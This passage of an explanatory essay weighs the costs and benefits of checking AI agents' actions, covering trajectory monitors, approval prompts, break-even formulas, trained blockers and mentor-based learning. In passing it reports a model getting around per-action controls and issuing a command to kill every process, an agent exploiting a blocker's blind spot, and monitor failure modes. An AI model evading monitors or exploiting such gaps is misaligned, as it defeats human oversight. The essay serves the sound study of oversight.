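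In another test, the monitor could block actions by two small language models in scenarios containing an attack. For one model, the share of runs in which an unsafe action took effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0%, while the number of legitimate tasks it completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. The median check took 24 milliseconds. However, the monitor depends on complete records. When some were missing, it detected only 63.8% of cumulative violations. It also blocked anything it classified as unknown, which reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to 76.7%.

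A language model can judge sequences for which nobody has written tracking rules. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor that reads the task, the access rules, a limited amount of the history and the proposed action, then decides whether the agent should continue, ask the user or stop. The training examples mark three points in each unsafe run: the first step where the risk is visible, the step that breaks the rules, and the last step where stopping would still prevent the harm.

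During training, the monitor scores 1 for letting the agent continue before any risk is visible, and −1 for interrupting it. Once the risk is visible but the agent hasn't broken a rule, asking scores 1 and stopping scores 0.5. At the last step when someone can still prevent the harm, stopping scores 1 and everything else scores −1. In the invoice case, the monitor would learn to ask about the raw rows when the agent copies them and to stop the agent if it tries to send them.

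The table shows results on 4,033 recorded agent runs from five sets. A miss is an unsafe run in which the monitor didn't intervene in time. The third column shows how often the monitor let a safe run finish without interrupting.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs missed | Safe runs left alone |
|---|---|---|
| StepSafe, larger version | 21.7% | 74.8% |
| StepSafe, smaller version | 27.6% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 88.5% |
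| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 82.5% |
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 34.7% |

ShieldAgent missed the fewest unsafe runs, but only because it flagged nearly two thirds of the safe ones. Claude Sonnet 5, a general-purpose model, missed about as many unsafe runs as the larger StepSafe model and raised less than half as many false alarms. The best argument for StepSafe is that it is small and anyone can run it.

The larger StepSafe model interrupted about a quarter of safe runs, partly because a monitor can raise a false alarm at every step. Even the 0.4% false-alarm rate that Anthropic reported for auto mode would interrupt about 15% of 40-step runs if the software checked every step and its errors were independent. Splitting a task into smaller steps therefore leads to more interruptions unless the monitor becomes more accurate at each step.

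These interruptions would add only about 8 seconds per office task on average, if a quarter of tasks raised an alarm and a person spent 33 seconds on each. The greater danger is that people would stop taking the alarms seriously. If one run in 1,000 were unsafe, the larger StepSafe model would raise more than 300 false alarms for each real one. The ratio could be lower in ordinary work, where safe runs may look less suspicious than those in the tests.

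OpenAI added a monitor of this kind after its long-running model sometimes got around controls that checked actions one at a time. The monitor reviews the whole run as it develops and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether the model continues. OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved, and reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. It gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate, and the model didn't always attempt the same thing in the replay.

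OpenAI judged everything the safeguards missed to be of low severity. In one case, the model issued a command to end every process on the machine that it had permission to end. The monitor allowed the command, but it timed out before it ran, so the low rating reflects only what happened.

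## When the overhead of checking is worth paying

Whether a check is worth making depends on how likely the action is to do harm, how serious the harm would be, and how likely the reviewer is to stop it. In the office task, reading a consequence summary before the agent sends the email takes about half a minute and might keep the suppliers' bank details from going to the wrong company.

### The break-even rule

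Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *H* the loss if it goes ahead, *d* the detection rate and *c* the full cost of a check. Without a check, the expected loss is pH. With one, the harm occurs only if the reviewer misses it, so the expected cost is p(1 − d)H + c. The check is worth making when

p × d × H > c.

The full cost includes more than the reviewer's time. If a check takes *t* hours of a person who earns *w* an hour, delays other work at a cost of *D*, and stops a share *f* of harmless actions at a cost of *B* each, then

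c = wt + D + (1 − p)fB.

The last term, the cost of refusing harmless actions, can be large. If a reviewer refuses 10% of harmless actions and each refusal wastes a minute of work at $60 an hour, refusals add an average of about 10 cents to the cost of each check.

A 16-second check at $60 an hour costs $0.27, not counting delays and wrong refusals. The table shows how large the loss from a harmful action must be for the check to pay for itself if one action in 10,000 is harmful, using detection rates from Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers.

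| Who checks | Harmful actions the check stops | Break-even loss |
|---|---|---|
| A person who does as well as the testers | 13.6% | $20,000 |
| A person who does as well as auto mode | 89% | $3,000 |
| A person added after auto mode | 0.6% | $470,000 |

The last figure is so high because auto mode let through 116 of the 1,053 commands and the testers stopped only 6 of those 116, so almost all of the person's checking duplicates the software's.

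Software is also cheaper to run. In August 2026, Anthropic stopped charging most Claude Code subscribers for the computing the classifier uses, so its main drawbacks for them are delay and wrongly blocked work. If these cost 2 cents per action, a check that detects 89% of harmful actions would break even when a harmful action causes a loss of about $225.

These thresholds are unreliable because they combine figures from different groups of people. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers spent about 16 seconds on a plain prompt and stopped 45% of unsafe requests. The 13.6% comes from testers who may have clicked "yes" almost at once. If they took 2 seconds, each check cost 3 cents and the first threshold falls from $20,000 to about $2,500. The rate of 1 harmful action in 10,000 is an assumption, and if harmful actions were ten times as common, every threshold would be a tenth as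 high.

An attentive expert would also do much better than the testers. If an expert took two minutes and stopped 80% of the harmful actions that auto mode misses, the check would cost $2 instead of 27 cents, but the break-even loss would fall from $470,000 to about $227,000.

Using times and detection rates from a single study avoids part of the problem, and Hossain and colleagues measured both for each of their approval screens. At the same wage and the same *p*, their plain prompt breaks even at a loss of about $6,000. Below that, neither it nor the consequence summary is worth using. The summary costs 28 cents more per check, twice as much as the plain prompt, but it stops more unsafe requests (76%) and becomes the better choice when the loss exceeds about $9,100. Between $6,000 and $9,100, the plain prompt is better. The full log is never the best choice, because it took longer than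 the summary and stopped fewer unsafe requests. These thresholds would probably be higher in ordinary work, where unsafe requests are rarer and easier to miss.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

The break-even rule is a special case of an older one. In 1999 Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and estimated the chance that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut could open the calendar and fill in the appointment, ask whether the user wanted it to, or do nothing. It chose whichever had the highest expected utility, which for acting is

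q × U(act, wanted) + (1 − q) × U(act, unwanted),

where *q* is the chance that the user wants the action and *U* is the value of each outcome. The formulas for asking and doing nothing have the same form. As *q* rises, the best choice usually changes from doing nothing to asking, and then from asking to acting, so two threshold probabilities are enough to make the decision. LookOut let users set them directly.

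For an agent's actions, let *v* be the value of an action the user wants and *H* the loss from one they don't, so that p = 1 − q. The expected values are then:

- acting: qv − pH
- asking: qv − p(1 − d)H − c
- doing nothing: 0

By the break-even rule, asking is better than acting when pdH > c. Suppose an action is worth $5 if the user wants it and costs $100 if they don't, and that a 27-cent question always gets the right answer. The agent should act if it is more than 99.7% sure the user wants the action, ask if it is between about 5% and 99.7% sure, and otherwise do nothing.

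The third option matters most when losses are large and reviewers miss most harmful actions. If a harmful action would cost $1 million, *p* is 1 in 10,000 and the reviewer stops 13.6% of harmful actions, asking for approval is far better than acting without a check. But the expected loss after the check is still about $86. If the action is worth less than that to the user, the agent shouldn't be able to take it. An organisation that responds to a serious risk only by adding an approval prompt may overlook this option.

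Horvitz also assumed that how much an interruption disrupts users depends on what they are doing. He measured how long people spent reading a message before they opened the calendar, and LookOut waited about that long before offering help. If the user ignored its question, it displayed an apology and disappeared. An approval prompt can't disappear like this, because the agent is waiting for an answer.

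LookOut's mistakes also did little harm. When it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week, and a user who didn't want the calendar could close it. Zhou and colleagues point out that Horvitz's model covers single decisions, whereas an agent's steps depend on one another.

*A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023) describes a program that learns when to hand over to a person. In one experiment, the program chose between an automatic controller and a human operator for each of 1,200 attempts to push a block. Each use of the operator carried a penalty of 1, and each failure carried a penalty of 3, 5 or 7.

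| Cost of a failure | Attempts by the person | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 281 | 629 |
| 5 | 332 | 820 |
| 7 | 421 | 1,067 |

As the break-even rule predicts, the program relied on the person more when the failure cost was higher. If a person had made every attempt without failing, the total cost would have been 1,200, so the program saved almost half at the lowest failure cost but only 11% at the highest. The advantage of autonomy therefore shrinks quickly as the failure cost rises, even when the learner chooses sensibly when to rely on a person.

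### What the simple rule leaves out

The rule treats each check as separate, but earlier checks can make later ones less reliable. Suppose a session includes a payment that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, with a possible loss of $10,000. If 50 earlier prompts reduce detection from 17% to 5%, as the results for Anthropic's testers suggest, the check on the payment prevents $0.50 of expected loss instead of $1.70. That $1.20 of lost protection is small compared with the $13 the earlier prompts cost in time. But if the payment could lose $1 million, the lost protection is worth $120, or $2.40 per earlier prompt, which is about nine times what each one costs in time.

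A chance to repair the damage later also changes the calculation. If a later review would find the harm with probability *g* and repairing it would cost *R*, the loss to use in the rule is

(1 − g)H + gR.

If the final review will almost certainly find a wrong figure, the effective loss is close to *R*, perhaps a minute's work. Finding out later that an email went to the wrong company doesn't undo the mistake, so *R* is nearly as large as *H* and the later review adds little protection.

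The rule also compares averages, which suits a company that makes thousands of small payments. But if a loss would bankrupt the company, there may be no later gains to offset it, so the company should pay more for a check than the average loss would justify.

Rare harms are hard to estimate. If an agent has taken *N* independent actions without harm, the chance of that record was (1 − p)^N. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

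p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N.

Supporting a claim that *p* is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 harmless actions, or 750 office tasks. This calculation makes the strong assumption that the actions are independent. Thousands of harmless edits to one project are only weak evidence about edits to a new project, and a clean record is no evidence of how the agent would respond to an attacker who hasn't yet tried. The calculation also assumes that someone noticed any harm that occurred. If people notice only 13.6% of it, the bound on *p* rises from 3/N to about 22/N.

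Proving that a check is unnecessary is expensive. To show that pdH is below *c*, an organisation needs about 3dH/c harmless actions. Checking each one at a cost of *c* comes to about 3dH in total. With a reliable reviewer, that is almost three times the loss the organisation wants to prevent. For a possible loss of $1 million and 89% detection, it would have to check about 10 million actions. A record of harmless actions can therefore justify dropping checks where mistakes cost little, but seldom where a mistake could be disastrous.

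Finally, the person who decides whether to check may not bear the full loss. Suppose an agent could leak the bank details of 1,000 customers. The company expects a leak to cost it $5,000 in staff time and lost business, and each customer would lose $50. At the testers' detection rate, a check breaks even when the potential loss is $20,000, so a company that counts only its own loss would skip it. Including the customers' losses brings the total to $55,000, which makes the check worthwhile.

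A company that checks its agent less keeps the time it saves, so it has a reason to underestimate the risk. *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) mentions Tay, a chatbot that reproduced thousands of offensive tweets before Microsoft withdrew it. Much of the harm from such a failure falls on people who had no say in how closely the company watched the system. Making the company pay for that harm would bring its decision about how much to check closer to the right one, provided that the victims could trace the harm to the company and it could afford to pay.

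### A fixed budget of attention

Many organisations don't decide how much each check is worth. They have a certain number of reviewers, and need to use their time well. If checking action *i* takes *t_i* seconds, the reviewers prevent the most harm by starting with the actions for which

p_i × d_i × H_i / t_i

is highest, and working down the list until their time runs out. Someone with half an hour a day can make about 112 checks of 16 seconds. If the last of them still prevents much more loss than it costs, the organisation should hire more reviewers. If it prevents less, the reviewer should stop early.

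This method doesn't require putting a value on attention, but a person or a program has to rank the actions before the reviewer sees them. Turan, who describes oversight as allocating limited attention, shows how unreliable such a ranking can be. On a deliberately difficult set, his scoring model could catch every dangerous action only by also referring nearly every safe one to the reviewer. He also had a language model label the 125 actions in three roles. It called 45 of them safe in its cautious role and 87 in its pragmatic role, so the reviewer would have 80 actions to examine under the cautious standard and 38 under the pragmatic one.

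The penalties assigned to each kind of error matter as much as the ranking. Turan set the penalty for an unnecessary interruption at 1 and for letting through an action that should have been blocked at 50. At that ratio, an interruption is worthwhile if the chance that the action should be blocked is above 2%. A quarter of his examples were actions that should have been blocked, so the policy with the lowest total penalty was to refer almost everything. He warns that a less extreme ratio would lead to a different result.

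Setting a budget also means assuming that reviewers work equally well until it runs out. In Turan's simulation they tire, so the safest policy refers only some of the actions to them, but how many depends on a fatigue curve that Turan assumed. A budget also doesn't limit total harm, because it only gives the best use of the available attention, and that attention may be far too little.

### Training software to take over

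Another approach is to have a person check actions at the start, then train a program on those checks to take over. Saunders and colleagues tested this on Atari games. A person watched a slowed-down game for about four hours and blocked any move that would cause a "catastrophe", such as touching the coyote in *Road Runner*. A program called the Blocker learned to imitate these decisions, then took over the checking for the rest of the agent's training.

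The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in *Pong* and *Space Invaders*, where the catastrophes were simple. In *Road Runner*, it reduced deaths from 5 in 1,000 frames to 1 in 10,000. An early version had failed after 16 million frames, when the agent learned to score more by waiting for the coyote in a corner at the top of the screen, where the Blocker apparently didn't detect the danger. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the human labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

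They estimate the human time needed as

C = t × ρ × N,

where *t* is the time per label, ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophe, and *N* is the number of catastrophes the Blocker must see. In *Pong* these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which gives about 4.4 hours. But the agent soon learned to avoid catastrophes, and ρ rose to about 100,000. With an agent that careful from the start, labelling would have taken 110 days without a break. For *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with many rooms to explore, the researchers expected at least a year.

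Harmful examples are therefore harder to collect from a safer agent. If one office action in 10,000 is harmful and each label takes 16 seconds, collecting 120 harmful examples would take about 5,300 hours and cost $320,000. If one in every ten actions were a planted harmful example, the reviewer would need just over 5 hours, but the software would learn to recognise planted cases, which may not resemble real ones.

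*Look Before You Leap* (2021) used a similar shortcut with simulated robots. Its researchers often started the robot near an obstacle, and hid the penalties for collisions so that the robot wouldn't learn to avoid collisions too soon. Human oversight took 3 to 5 hours, at about a tenth of a second per label. People could label that quickly only because collisions were the only kind of danger.

The method of Saunders and colleagues requires an environment slow enough for a person to step in, and harm that a person can prevent just before it happens. They deliberately chose catastrophes that can be prevented this late, which excludes most cumulative harm. The Blocker must also be almost perfect and remain active at all times. In *Pong*, an agent that only received penalties for catastrophes kept returning to them because it periodically forgot how bad they were.

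The human labels also have to be accurate. If a reviewer stops 13.6% of dangerous actions, the other 86.4% train the software to approve actions like them.

### Agents that ask less as they learn

The agent could also decide when it needs help. Two groups of researchers have proved that, under certain conditions, an agent can ask for help less and less often without becoming unsafe. In their models, the agent asks a *mentor*, who chooses the action instead of approving one. This avoids a weakness of approval, which is that a person may fail to recognise a dangerous plan even if they would never have followed it themselves. Choosing the action need not take longer than approving it, since doing a step of the office task by hand is slightly quicker than checking it.

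*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that considers many possible models of the world. The agent takes the most probable models until they cover a share β of its belief, such as 95%, and chooses the plan that has the best worst-case result across them. It asks a mentor for help when the mentor seems likely to do much better than this plan, or when every plan might earn nothing.

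Suppose the agent has never deleted a customer database. One of its models matches the real world exactly, except that deleting such a database ends all reward forever. Nothing the agent has seen can rule this model out. If β is high enough, the model stays in the set, and the agent either avoids the deletion or leaves the decision to the mentor, even if nobody has told it that deletions are bad.

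Cohen and Hutter prove that the chance of the agent itself ever causing a given unprecedented event is at most

(1 − β)/(c_E × w),

where *w* is the agent's initial belief in the true model and *c_E* is its belief in the matching disaster model as a fraction of *w*. If c_E × w is one in a thousand, β must be 99.999% to keep the risk below 1%. They also prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the chance of asking falls to zero.

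These results assume that the true model is among those the agent considers, and that the designers trust the mentor not to cause the disaster. The method is far too slow to compute in realistic settings, and the proofs don't establish how long the agent takes to stop asking. The protection also ends once the event has happened, for example if the mentor carelessly deletes one customer database.

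*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) first shows that, in general, an agent that asks its mentor for help less and less often will almost certainly cause a catastrophe eventually in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Suppose there are 10,000 kinds of situation, each with its own right answer, and the agent has asked about 1,000 of them. In the rest it has to guess between two actions, and a wrong guess has an average 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. Over a million steps the agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 1 in 77,000.

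The outlook improves if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern the agent can learn. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent knows a set of possible policies that includes the mentor's, and that standard methods could learn the right one if mistakes were harmless. They also assume *local generalisation*, meaning that what the mentor would do in a similar situation is nearly as safe in this one. Their agent keeps a weighted list of possible policies. It sometimes asks the mentor for help at random and uses the answers to update the weights. It also asks when its situation is unlike any earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is considering.

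Under these assumptions, the agent's total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor falls towards zero as the number of steps *T* grows, and so does the share of steps on which it asks. The decline can be very slow. If *n* numbers describe each situation, the main term in the bound on the share of steps with a question is

T^(−1/(4n + 2)).

Ignoring constants and logarithms, an agent taking a million steps could ask on up to 10% of them when *n* is 1, and up to 72% when *n* is 10. These are worst-case limits. A real agent might ask far less often, but the proof doesn't guarantee this.

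*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also do useful work. Some of the agent's actions can't be undone, and the environment is never reset after a mistake. Averaged over time, the agent's reward approaches what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. This is a stricter standard than Cohen and Hutter's, which compares the agent with the mentor from wherever the agent has ended up. An agent that has already made good outcomes impossible can meet the weaker standard, because the mentor could do no better from there.

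All of these guarantees depend on the mentor, and mentors make mistakes. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot and took over when it seemed to be failing. Their actions were better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. Steering a robot arm is a different skill from approving a payment, but the result is a reason not to assume that every human correction is right. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to use the agent for a purpose where no mentor is almost always safe.

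### A file edit, a payment and a production deletion

Three example actions show how these methods differ. The two more serious ones get slower, more careful checks. The figures are again illustrative.

| | Reversible file edit | $2,000 payment | Production deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Loss | $1 | $2,000 | $500,000 |
| Time and cost of check | 16 s, $0.27 | 1 min, $1 | 10 min, $10 |
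| Detection rate | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Expected loss prevented | $0.01 | $1.60 | $400 |

Checking the file edit individually isn't worthwhile, even with a perfect reviewer. An error in it is an ordinary mistake, so the person can find it when reviewing a later batch, at intervals set by the square-root rule. That changes if the file is a script that runs as soon as the agent saves it, because version control can restore the file but can't undo what the script did.

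The payment is only just worth checking. At these rates, a one-minute check pays for itself on payments above $1,250. If the bank could usually recover half the money, that limit would double and this payment could go through unchecked. A payment to a new supplier might be ten times as likely to be wrong, in which case anything over $125 would be worth checking. The software should also track the total of the payments, or an agent could make many just below the limit.

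Software should check the deletion first, then an expert. If the software stops 89% of harmful deletions and the expert stops 80% of the rest, the expert's ten minutes cost $10 and prevent another $44 of expected loss. The expert may find the remaining cases harder, as Anthropic's testers did, but stopping only 30% of them would still prevent about $16. A reviewer with limited time should examine deletions first, then payments, then edits.

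A replacement is easiest to train for file edits, which need it least. At these rates, collecting 120 harmful examples would take 53 hours of labelling for file edits, 2,000 hours for payments and 20,000 hours for production deletions. It would also require 120,000 production deletions, which few companies would ever make.

An agent that asks when a situation looks unfamiliar would soon stop asking about routine edits. Payments are harder, because two account numbers can differ by one digit and belong to different people. Most measures of similarity would rate the two numbers as almost identical, so the agent could wrongly apply what it learned about one account to the other. The agent needs an exact comparison with a list of approved accounts, which ordinary software can do.

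With a good backup, having an expert check the deletion after the software does may not be worth $10. If restoring the data would cost $5,000, the expert's check prevents only 44 cents of expected loss. This holds only if someone has tested the backup and the agent can't delete it too.
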